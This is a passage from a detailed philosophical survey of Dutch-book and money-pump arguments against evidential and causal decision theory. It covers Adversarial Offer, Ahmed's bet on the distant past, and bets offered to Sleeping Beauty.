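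The case for paying depends on what the prisoner learns when he sees a red light. Some philosophers hold that he learns only that at least one of the two lights is red, because his memory loss prevents him from telling which one he is looking at. Paying can't affect whether this is true, since he can pay only after a red light has appeared. His confidence that the coin landed tails would then be 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84%, whether he pays or not, so an evidentialist would keep the dollar.

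Most philosophers reject this view, but Isaacs and Levinstein also make it irrelevant by adding a second coin toss. It decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. The prisoner now can't have the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he learns that the dim light is red, and everyone can agree on how he should respond. With 400 prisoners who pay at every red light and 400 who never pay, their probabilities give these results on average:

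| Prisoners | Tortured, if dim light is red | Tortured, if dim light is green | Tortured overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 189 of 218 (86.7%) | 11 of 182 (6.0%) | 200 of 400 |
| Never pay | 180 of 200 (90%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 200 of 400 |

Torture is less common among the payers in both columns, yet the captors torture half of those who pay and half of those who don't. By paying at the first light, 18 prisoners turn a dim second light red that would otherwise have been green. The coin landed tails for nine of them, so half are tortured. That rate is lower than among the other prisoners with a red dim light and higher than among those with a green one. Moving these 18 from the green column to the red therefore lowers the percentage in both, without sparing anyone.

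The payers also see an average of 1.09 red lights each, so they end up $1.09 poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein use this to turn Ahmed and Price's argument against evidentialists. People who don't pay do better on average, and everyone can see this in advance, so evidentialists are committed to an option that foreseeably does worse. The opportunity reply doesn't help the payers, because the coin works the same way for both groups.

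An evidentialist can again answer that the prisoner should compare himself only with people who have seen what he has seen. The table then favours paying, just as the baseball results favoured betting on the Red Sox once the predictor had spoken. In a related discussion of bets that involve memory loss, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that a loss visible from the start doesn't show that a later choice is mistaken. Even an evidentialist would commit never to pay if he could bind himself before the first light.

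But the comparison is harder to trust here than in the baseball game. The bettor there couldn't influence which announcement she heard, whereas the payers' percentages are lower only because payments changed some of the lights. Isaacs and Levinstein say that EDT in effect recommends paying now to get evidence that one paid in the past. That evidence would be good news, because it would make the present red light less alarming, but it isn't worth paying a dollar for.

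Ahmed has defended EDT against the ostrich charge by defining "ostrich-like" more narrowly. On his definition, an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend this, and they don't insist on the label. They object that the prisoner spends money on a change in his evidence that does nothing for him.

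Some of the usual defences also seem unavailable. Eells's appeal to inclinations that the agent can already feel doesn't help, because no predictor has relied on them here. The later light depends on whether the prisoner actually pays, and noticing his inclination to pay doesn't remove that connection. The memory loss isn't essential either. Isaacs and Levinstein note that twins who are sure to make the same choices would raise the same problem.

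An evidentialist could avoid paying by accepting only ratifiable options. Once the prisoner is sure that he always pays, he has already discounted the red light, and keeping this particular dollar would leave him no more likely to be tortured. Paying is therefore not ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge this response but doubt that rationality requires ratifiable choices, since some decisions, like the one between the two doors, have no ratifiable option. The requirement would also make the evidentialist give up one-boxing, her best-known result. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because someone who is sure of taking one box can still get $1,000 more by taking both.

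## Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist at a profit

The prisoner who pays a dollar for red lights is an evidentialist. In Adversarial Offer, a sale designed by Oesterheld and Conitzer, a causalist pays money she could have kept by not buying.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. The buyer and seller both think his prediction has a 75% chance of being right. She is risk-neutral and has no coin or other device that would make her choice harder to predict.

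| Option | He expected B1 | He expected B2 | He expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Anyone who buys a box finds it empty three times out of four. Buying therefore has an expected return of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an evidentialist buys nothing. The seller gains an average of $0.25 per sale.

A causalist buys a box whatever she believes about the seller's prediction. Let p1 be her confidence, before she chooses, that he expected her to buy B1, and p2 her confidence that he expected her to buy B2. Each box holds $3 unless he expected her to buy it, so the causal value of buying B1 is 3(1 − p1) − 1, and that of buying B2 is 3(1 − p2) − 1. Since p1 and p2 add up to at most 1, they can't both be greater than one half, so she must think at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full. That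 box is worth at least $1.50 to her, so buying it looks like a gain of at least $0.50.

Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller, because she now knows which box she bought. She is 75% confident that it is empty, so she values it at only $0.75. As with the two envelopes, she could have foreseen that she would regret her choice.

The seller can also profit with much less accurate predictions. Suppose he fills only the box he expects her to leave, and he is right with probability 1/2 + e, with e > 0. If he puts X dollars in that box, she values at least one box at X/2 or more, so at a price of $1 she buys whenever X is above 2. He pays out (1/2 − e) × X on average, so he profits whenever X is below 2/(1 − 2e). There is always an amount between these limits. If he is right 55% of the time, the limits are $2 and about $2.22. If he puts in $2.10, she expects to gain at least 5 cents, while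 he gains 1 − 0.45 × 2.10 dollars, or 5.5 cents, on average.

### A loss she could have declined

Two-boxers at least leave Newcomb's game with more money than they brought. Nobody can easily use the game to take money from them, because a causal decision theorist won't pay more to play than she expects to win. But the box seller profits on average from each sale.

The usual defense of causalists who end up poorer is also weaker here. Casey can say that taking one box in the rounds she actually faced would have earned her $1,000 less per round, but the buyer would have earned 25 cents more on average by keeping her dollar. The buyer therefore does worse than she could have done even if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, as causalists think we should.

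The causal decision theorist can still point out that evidentialists decline to buy two boxes that are probably full. Suppose the seller divides his mistakes equally between the other two predictions. When someone buys nothing, each box is then full with probability 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875, so buying one would have gained her 0.875 × 3 − 1 = $1.625 on average. Under the rule that Chloe finally adopts in Gallow's dialogue, buying either box is better than buying nothing, because a buyer would have done only 25 cents better on average by declining, while someone who declines would have done $1.625 better by buying. The evidentialist can answer, as she did about the envelopes, that people who buy boxes seldom find the money.

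### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller made his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will cancel the offer if she pays him $0.20. He hasn't tried to predict whether she will accept, and she can't bind herself on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday. A causalist reasons as follows:

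1. If she refuses to pay, she will buy a box on Tuesday, though she may not know which one.
2. Whichever box she buys, there is only a 25% chance that it will hold $3.
3. So refusing has an expected return of 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25.
4. Paying costs only $0.20, so she should pay.

She ends up 20 cents poorer in every state, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A causalist can accept the second step, though it may look like evidentialist reasoning. Causalists ignore such correlations only when evaluating their present options, and on Monday the purchase is still a later choice. Paying is sensible, given what she will do on Tuesday. An evidentialist who expected to become a causalist overnight would also pay.

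A simpler scheme would be to sell her a box and then charge her a small fee to return it. This might fail because a causalist could foresee that she would return the box and so not buy it. A Dutch book may also prove little if the bookmaker knows more than his victim. To avoid this problem, a third person can make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over, so that the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer.

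In Newcomb Coin Toss, Eva also pays to prevent herself from buying later, but she gains money if the coin lands heads, whereas the causalist who pays on Monday loses money whatever happens.

### Predictable buyers and hidden coins

Any edge over chance in predicting a causalist is enough for the seller to profit, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict her well enough. People are also bad at being unpredictable, even when others can take advantage of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

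A causal decision theorist could insist that a predictable person isn't really following CDT. But suppose the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code. The seller can predict the program's choice by running it. If following CDT requires being unpredictable, no such program could follow it, and we would need another theory of how predictable agents should choose.

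A coin might help a human buyer. The seller always fills at least one box, so if he can't predict how her coin will land, she gains at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 on average by letting it choose a box. But standard CDT never requires her to use the coin. It values a random choice at an average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the value of the better box. She is therefore at most indifferent between the coin and the better box, and if she breaks ties alphabetically, she will buy B1 every time and the seller will profit.

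Suppose she tosses a coin whenever she is indifferent. The seller could leave both boxes empty whenever he predicts that she will toss a coin. This may not work, because if she thinks he expects a toss, she will think the boxes are empty and buy nothing. So he watches her, and empties the boxes if he sees her reach for a coin. Tossing it would now cause her to lose her dollar, so even by causal standards she has a reason not to, and she is back in the original game, where she buys a box.

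A seller who notices every private method of randomizing may seem far-fetched, since he might have to detect the buyer silently counting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is no harder to imagine than predicting her choice in the first place. That is a fair reply in a debate that began with Newcomb's predictor, but the need for such a seller makes the improved scheme less worrying in real life than the simple one.

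Another reply is that the game is irrelevant because CDT was never meant for people who face such sellers, so losing money in it doesn't count against the theory. But the game closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists have long used to show the merits of their theory. They can't easily treat Newcomb's problem as evidence and dismiss this game as irrelevant.

### Whether Monday and Tuesday can disagree

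A causalist may accept that she pays on Monday but deny that this counts against her. Causalists also change their minds about one-boxing after Newcomb's predictor has examined them, and evidentialists change theirs after seeing inside transparent boxes. Most philosophers don't count the causalist's change of mind against CDT.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller has already made his prediction, and the buyer learns nothing relevant to it between Monday and Tuesday. She evaluates Tuesday's purchase differently only because it has become her present choice. They also point out that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility, and CDT is a version of that rule. It would be odd to accept Dutch books as support for the rule and then ignore them when they count against CDT.

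In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz argues that the difference between present and future choices does matter. An agent directly controls only what she does now, so she should treat her later choices as if they were someone else's. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma end up worse off than if both had cooperated, but this doesn't show that either chose badly, because neither could have brought about mutual cooperation alone.

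The analogy explains why a series of sensible choices can have a bad overall result. But it fits the buyer imperfectly, because the players in a prisoner's dilemma want different things, while she wants the same money on both days. It also doesn't explain the original sale, in which she makes only one decision and loses 25 cents on average.

### Repairs that give up a little

Some causalists might prefer to change their theory while keeping two-boxing. They could allow only ratifiable options, but Adversarial Offer has none. If the buyer is sure of buying one box, the other looks better, and if she is sure of buying neither, she thinks both are probably full, so buying one looks better. Tossing a coin is ratifiable if the seller can't predict how it will land, but not if he leaves both boxes empty whenever he expects a coin toss.

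A more ambitious repair is to evaluate complete policies. On Tuesday the buyer would then follow whatever policy she would have chosen on Monday, much like McClennen's resolute chooser. Her policies are to pay the $0.20, to refuse and buy B1, to refuse and buy B2, or to refuse and buy nothing. In every state, refusing and buying nothing leaves her 20 cents better off than paying, so she won't pay.

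She therefore avoids the certain loss, but she may not gain much. The seller made his prediction on Sunday, so even on Monday a policy of buying one of the boxes has a causal value of at least $0.50. If she chooses the policy with the highest causal value, she will refuse to pay $0.20, buy a box, and lose $0.25 on average. The repair makes no difference in the original sale, which involves only one decision.

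Evaluating policies also makes seemingly irrelevant choices matter. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor examines her, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. On Thursday she would have committed herself to taking one box, so under this repair she takes one on Saturday. If she had made no decision on Thursday, she would have no earlier policy to follow and would take both. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that a causalist can accept that the peppermint decision makes this difference. They also ask what happens if the buyer's spouse deals with the seller on Monday. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory, but it is unclear whose policy the buyer should follow on Tuesday.

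They find it more promising to give up the assumption that the buyer has one exact probability for each state. She may instead consider several probability distributions, some in which B1 is probably empty and some in which B2 is, and judge each option by its expected value under the distribution that is worst for it. If the chance that each box is full could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, buying either one has a worst-case value of 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70, so she buys neither. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution.

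This repair avoids both losses and preserves the main argument for two-boxing, but it has a drawback. Some philosophers hold that a rational person should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, where one wins exactly when the other loses. The two boxes are roughly complementary bets, and the cautious buyer turns both down. If she had no clear idea how well the seller predicts, she would turn them down even if he were guessing at random, and so miss an average gain of $0.50.

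A causalist could also keep exact probabilities and dislike risk. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that in similar games with a safe option, CDT recommends the risky choice only to people who are neutral about risk. A risk-averse buyer may well prefer keeping her dollar to an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. But her dislike of risk protects her less against a better predictor, who can offer more and still profit. If the seller is right 90% of the time, he can put $9 in the boxes and still make 10 cents on average. The buyer would then think she had at least an even chance of gaining $8, and otherwise would lose $1, so only someone very averse to risk would refuse.

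### Staying undecided

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that a causalist should buy either box. The proof that one box looks worth at least $1.50 uses her confidence before she began to deliberate. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT requires an option to have the highest causal value at the moment of choice, when her inclinations have already affected her beliefs. Neither buying a box nor walking away meets this condition.

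Schwarz concludes that the causal decision theorist should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit for the same reason as someone who chooses by flipping a hidden coin. She then has no reason to pay the $0.20, and she does better than an evidentialist, who earns nothing.

But if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, no choice is stable and neither is any state of indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitively clear that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, which would solve the problem. He also considers that the rules of rationality may not apply here, so that no option is permitted and none is forbidden. In that case, a buyer who expects to buy a box anyway should pay on Monday, but CDT wouldn't have approved the purchase that makes paying worthwhile.

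This is a good answer to the charge that CDT requires a certain loss, but it is less satisfying as advice. Schwarz has no settled recommendation for people facing a seller who predicts which box they end up with, as the rock-paper-scissors program predicts people's final moves. The causal formula alone also doesn't imply that buying nothing is better, so that verdict requires a further rule.

Schwarz thinks a game from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* is more puzzling. The player takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next (A for B, B for C or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with. He has put nothing in that box, $100 in the one after it, and an invoice for $100 in the one before it.

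Suppose she has taken A. If she is going to switch, A probably holds the bill for $100 and B nothing, so she loses $60 by switching and would have lost $100 by keeping A. If she is going to keep A, it probably holds nothing and B holds $100, so switching would have gained her $40. Switching is $40 better in both cases. A causalist therefore switches whichever box she took, and loses $60 for certain if the predictor is never wrong. An evidentialist keeps her box and breaks even.

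Remaining undecided doesn't help here, since switching is a stable choice. Schwarz instead gives a version of the opportunity reply. The box a causalist first takes usually contains a bill, while an evidentialist's contains nothing, so the setup is unfavourable to causalists, as it is in Newcomb's problem. But a causalist who takes A and switches to B could have saved $60, with the same contents in the boxes, by taking B at the start and keeping it. Schwarz accepts this but doesn't think it is a reason against switching, because by then she can no longer change her first choice.

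### Bets placed during and after a choice

The blog post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, by Abram Demski, gets a certain loss from the story of the traveller whom Death is waiting to meet. A causalist can stay where she is or run, and she is equally inclined to do either. By the causal formula she has a 50% chance of surviving whichever she does. Demski adds two bets, with amounts in units of utility:

| Time of offer | What she pays | What she receives |
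|---|---|---|
| While she is choosing | 1 | 3 if she survives |
| Just after she has chosen | 3 if she survives | 0.5 |

While she is choosing, the earlier bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she accepts it. Once she has chosen, she is sure that Death has predicted her choice, so she no longer expects to survive. She therefore accepts 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if she survives, which she thinks she will never have to keep. She loses 0.5 whether or not she survives, because she has paid 1 and received 0.5, and the two payments of 3 cancel out if she survives.

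She can foresee this from the beginning. But whether or not she accepts the earlier bet, she will get the later offer and won't be able to stop herself from taking it. Turning down the earlier bet therefore wouldn't protect her, and the bet still looks worth 0.5 to her. Unlike the box buyer, who pays to avoid a later mistake, she loses by making two trades that each look good when she makes them.

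The box seller's scheme relies on a particular arrangement of prices, while Demski hopes to exploit any difference between the causal and evidential values of an act. In the post, Demski concludes that the two values should be equal for every act the agent has some chance of performing. The less likely the act, the less she can lose, so the argument doesn't apply to acts she is certain not to perform. A commenter objects that an extra bet can change which act is best, which may also change what the act is evidence for. Demski suggests keeping the bets too small to affect the choice. Demski leaves open how much a Dutch book should count against a theory, and later replaced the post with a revised version of the argument.

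Ahmed has a similar Dutch book, which Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, examines closely. Someone can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and gains her $1 if he didn't. She can then bet that he was right, winning $0.50 if he was and losing $1.50 if he wasn't. Suppose she knows that she will take the bet. Her total payoffs are then:

| Option | He expected her to press | He expected her not to press |
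|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

Pressing guarantees a loss of $0.50, but it has the higher causal value if she is more than 50% confident that the predictor expected her to press. An evidentialist doesn't press the button and expects to gain $0.50.

Schwarz replies that even if she starts out 70% confident of this, she shouldn't simply act on it, because her confidence will change as she makes up her mind. She has three stable states: being sure she will press, being sure she won't, and being evenly undecided. On Schwarz's version of CDT, she should choose the stable state with the highest expected payoff, which is not pressing. She then doesn't press the button, wins her bet, and does as well as the evidentialist.

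The defence works only for some causalists. Someone who thinks any stable choice is permissible may have to allow pressing, though Schwarz isn't sure that pressing is stable on that view. Someone who acts on her initial confidence can face a sure loss. So this case gives causalists a reason to prefer versions of their theory on which an agent chooses between stable options as an evidentialist would.

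### A bet on the distant past

Those losses all depend on someone who can predict the agent. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed uses the laws of nature instead. Suzie believes in determinism, so she thinks the past and the laws together settle everything she does. She also thinks she is free, at least in that it makes sense for her to deliberate and take advice. Billy offers her two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that Suzie will now lower her hand. She chooses her bet by raising or lowering her hand.

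| Option | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | +$10 | −$1 |
| Lower her hand | +$1 | −$10 |

If she lowers her hand, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. She can work this out before she chooses. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and pubs, thought she should lower her hand.

Under CDT, she should raise her hand. Her choice can't affect what the world was like millions of years ago, so a causalist uses the same probability p for P when evaluating both options. Kment calculates in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that raising her hand has a causal value of 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, while lowering it has a causal value of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. The causal value of raising it is $9 higher whatever p is, even though she is certain to lose money by doing so.

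Most of the replies to Adversarial Offer don't apply to this bet. Suzie makes only one decision, so her perspective doesn't change between two stages. Raising her hand is $9 better under every probability distribution, so considering several of them makes no difference. It is also ratifiable, because once she is sure of raising her hand, she thinks lowering it would have cost her $10. She loses a dollar by following the same principle that supports two-boxing, which is that an agent should take an option that pays more in every state.

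A causalist could therefore treat the bet as a Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor and accept the loss. Ahmed answers that people judge the two cases differently. Many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor were infallible, but the causalists he asked about Suzie wanted her to lower her hand and denied that CDT advises otherwise. People can also easily dismiss an infallible predictor as science fiction, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

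The case doesn't need strict determinism either. Suppose the laws make some fact Q about the distant past 20% likely if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and costs $1 if it isn't, while lowering pays $1 if Q is true and costs $3 if it isn't. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but it loses 20 cents on average, while lowering gains 20 cents.

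Philosophers agree less about the case than Ahmed's survey suggests. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, has the opposite intuition, that raising the hand looks better. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, observes that causalists have mostly been suspicious of the intuitions behind such counterexamples, and that this has led the debate to an impasse.

Schwarz finds bets on the laws themselves more troubling. Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes someone who has good evidence that certain deterministic laws hold. She must either endorse them by raising her hand or deny them by not raising it. It seems obvious that she should endorse them. But suppose the laws are true and she is going to deny them. On a standard account of what would have happened if she had raised her hand, the past would have been the same, and a tiny violation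 of the laws would have made her raise it. Her endorsement would then have been false. By this reasoning, endorsing the laws never has a higher causal value than denying them, even if she is nearly certain that they are true. Fusco defends CDT against Elga partly by treating the laws as a kind of predictor.

### Which outcomes Suzie should take seriously

One way to rescue Suzie is to cross out the outcomes she knows can't happen. Under determinism, she can't raise her hand and win $10, or lower it and lose $10. Without those two outcomes, lowering is clearly better. Ahmed replies that causalists can't delete them without changing their theory, because CDT requires her to consider what would happen if she acted otherwise while the past stayed the same.

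In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose keeping the causal formula but having the agent ignore an outcome if she is certain that reaching it by a given act would break the laws of nature. Suzie then ignores the $10 prize and the $10 loss, so she lowers her hand.

Kment objects that adding a coin defeats this proposal. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. She can now win or lose with either movement without any violation of the laws, so she has no outcome to ignore. The causal value of raising her hand is 0.6p + 0.4, and that of lowering it is 0.6p, so she should still raise it. But P is false whenever she raises her hand and true whenever she lowers it, so she has a 40% chance of winning if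 she raises it (the coin must have landed heads) and a 60% chance if she lowers it (the coin must have landed tails).

James Joyce, by contrast, defends raising the hand. As Kment reports, Joyce considers a version in which the agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain. Joyce argues that she isn't really making a choice if the past and the laws settle what she does, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that they don't. Under that assumption, she might well raise her hand and win $10, and raising is $9 better whatever probability she gives to Billy's proposition.

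Kment doubts that determinism would prevent a real choice, since the past might determine what someone does by determining that she makes a real decision to do it. He also describes a bet that makes Joyce's advice look costly:

| Option | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | +$1 |

If the agent should consider only the cases in which determinism is false, she should bet against it to win $1. But if she is 99% confident that determinism is true, that bet has an expected return of about −$990,000, while betting on determinism has an expected return of $990,000. A defender of Joyce would have to explain why the agent may ignore a possibility she thinks is almost certain.

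Kment's own theory combines CDT and EDT. When the agent evaluates an option, she assumes it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature. For Suzie, raising her hand is compatible with those facts only if P is false, so that option is worth −$1. Lowering her hand is compatible with them only if P is true, so that option is worth $1, and she chooses it.

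More generally, the value she gives each option is a weighted average of the value an evidentialist would give it, assuming that facts beyond her influence settle her choice, and the value a causalist would give it, assuming that they don't. The weight on the evidentialist's value is her confidence that such facts settle her choice, given that the option is compatible with them.

This explains Suzie's case without giving up CDT everywhere, but it has an unwelcome consequence for causalists in Newcomb's problem. Under Kment's theory, someone who is sure that nothing beyond her influence settles her choice should take both boxes. If she is sure that the past and the laws do settle it, she should take only the opaque box, even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Kment accepts this result and restricts the dominance principle to fit it. A determinist who uses his theory to avoid losing a dollar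 to Billy therefore also has to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's transparent box.

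## Bets offered to Sleeping Beauty

Evidentialists and causalists disagree about Suzie's bet even though they agree on the probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, philosophers also disagree about what the bettor should believe, so when she loses money, the fault may lie in her beliefs, in her decision theory, or only in the combination of the two.

### One waking or two

Elga brought the Sleeping Beauty problem to philosophers' attention in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all these rules, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

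Halfers say Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. It was 1/2 on Sunday, and they argue that waking gives her no evidence about the coin, because she already knew she would wake however it landed. Lewis defended this answer in 2001. Thirders, including Elga, say her credence should be 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

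Elga also has an argument that doesn't rely on repetition. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, since they don't need the result before then. So if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If the coin lands tails, waking on Monday and waking on Tuesday feel the same to her, so she should think those two awakenings equally likely too. Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails therefore each have a probability of 1/3.

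### Hitchcock's Dutch book

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the question with a Dutch book against halfers. A bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday waking | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday waking | No bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Everyone thinks the Sunday bet is fair, and a halfer who considers the waking bet on its own thinks it is fair too. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet, she takes them all and loses almost $5 however the coin lands. A thirder who considers the waking bet on its own values it at (1/3) × $10 − (2/3) × $10 = −$3.33 and turns it down.

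Hitchcock has the bookmaker sleep and wake when Beauty does, and lose his memory in the same way, so that he doesn't know more than she does. The bookmaker makes the same offer at every waking, and Beauty can know his whole plan in advance.

A similar scheme against thirders works only if the bookmaker knows more than Beauty. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that gains $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she takes one that loses $20 on heads and gains $10 on tails, which a thirder considers fair. If she takes each bet once, she loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the bookmaker repeats the second offer on Tuesday, she gains $10 twice after tails and ends up $5 ahead. If he makes it only on Monday and she knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. She then becomes 50% confident of heads and refuses the bet.

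Hitchcock's own scheme has a different weakness, which Arntzenius noticed in 2002 in a version of it. Beauty has the same evidence and desires at both wakings, so she can be sure she will choose the same way each time. An evidentialist therefore treats accepting now as evidence that, if the coin landed tails, she also accepts on the other day and loses $20 in total. An evidential halfer values accepting at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −$5, so she declines and avoids the sure loss. A causal halfer can't influence what she does at the other waking, so she ignores it and accepts.

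### Which belief goes with which theory

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, extends this point to thirders with a second Dutch book. The Sunday bet gains $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the bet at each waking loses $20 on heads and gains $5 on tails. Anyone who accepts every offer loses $5, since she ends up with 15 − 20 after heads and −15 + 5 + 5 after tails. The table gives the value of accepting each waking bet, compared with declining it:

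| Bettor | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | $0 | −$7.50 |
| Evidential halfer | −$5 | −$5 |
| Causal thirder | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| Evidential thirder | −$10 | $0 |

A few extra cents will persuade her to accept a bet she values at $0. Hitchcock's bets therefore guarantee a loss only for causal halfers, and Briggs's only for evidential thirders. Causal thirders and evidential halfers avoid both losses.

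Evidential halfers and causal thirders avoid Dutch books for the same reason. Let H and T be the net amounts a bet pays per waking after heads and after tails. An evidential halfer accepts if 0.5 × H + 0.5 × 2T is positive, because she expects to bet twice after tails. A causal thirder accepts if (1/3) × H + (2/3) × T is positive, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. The two sums always have the same sign, so both bettors accept exactly when the bet would make money on average over the whole experiment, using Sunday's probabilities. A collection of bets that each make money on average can't lose money in every state, so nobody can build a Dutch book against either bettor in the original problem.

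Briggs concludes that evidentialists should be halfers and causalists should be thirders. On this view, Hitchcock's result is an objection only to combining CDT with the belief that heads is 50% likely.

A causal halfer may deny even that. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz defends her using larger stakes. At each waking she can pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads, and on Sunday she can pay $65 for one worth $140 if it lands tails. Buying every ticket loses her $5 for certain. Yet whatever she does at the other waking, buying now is $10 better on average than declining. She is in a prisoner's dilemma with herself, and Schwarz thinks she should buy the ticket and accept the loss. She loses because her other self also follows CDT and buys. If her other self declined, she would gain $15 on average.

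This is the opportunity reply again, and it will satisfy people who already take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Others may find it odd to call Beauty's other waking self a partner, when both selves share one bank account and choose by the same theory. A causalist could also avoid the loss more easily by becoming a thirder.

### Telling Beauty that it is Monday

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, construct a Dutch book against Lewis's version of halfing, and Beauty can't avoid it by changing her decision theory. When Lewis's Beauty wakes, she assigns a probability of 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday. If someone then tells her that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday, and her probability for heads rises to 0.5 / 0.75, or 2/3.

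A bookmaker can use this against Beauty if she takes Hitchcock's Sunday bet. On Monday the bookmaker tells her the day and offers her a single bet that pays $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Her credence in heads is now 2/3, so she considers the bet fair, and a few extra cents are again enough to make her accept it. Her total is −15 + 10 after heads and 15 − 20 after tails, so she loses $5 either way. She makes no other bet after waking, so evidentialists and causalists calculate the Monday bet's value in the same way.

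This loss counts against Lewis's beliefs but not against those of double halfers, who keep their confidence in heads at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday and so refuse the second bet. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against Lewis's version without using bets. He supposes that Beauty dreams, and that her confidence in heads is 1/2 while she does. When she wakes and takes into account that the researchers have woken her today, it falls below 1/2. Ackermans derives this using only principles that Lewis's followers accept.

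### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops that assumption and constructs a Dutch book against evidentialists, whether halfers or thirders.

In Conitzer's variant, the researchers wake Beauty on both days, again erasing her memory in between. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, Beauty can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket worth $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

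| Monday, then Tuesday | Sunday ticket | Tickets in white or black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White, black | −$20 | +$9 twice | −$2 |
| Black, white | −$20 | +$9 twice | −$2 |
| Black, grey | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

The Sunday ticket has an expected gain of $1, so everyone buys it. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last row. Each of the other three rows contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each now has a probability of 1/3.

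A causalist values the $24 ticket at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −$2 and declines. An evidentialist thinks that if she buys it in a white room, she also buys it in a black one, so she values it at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = $4 and buys. She reasons the same way in a black room and ends up $2 poorer in every row.

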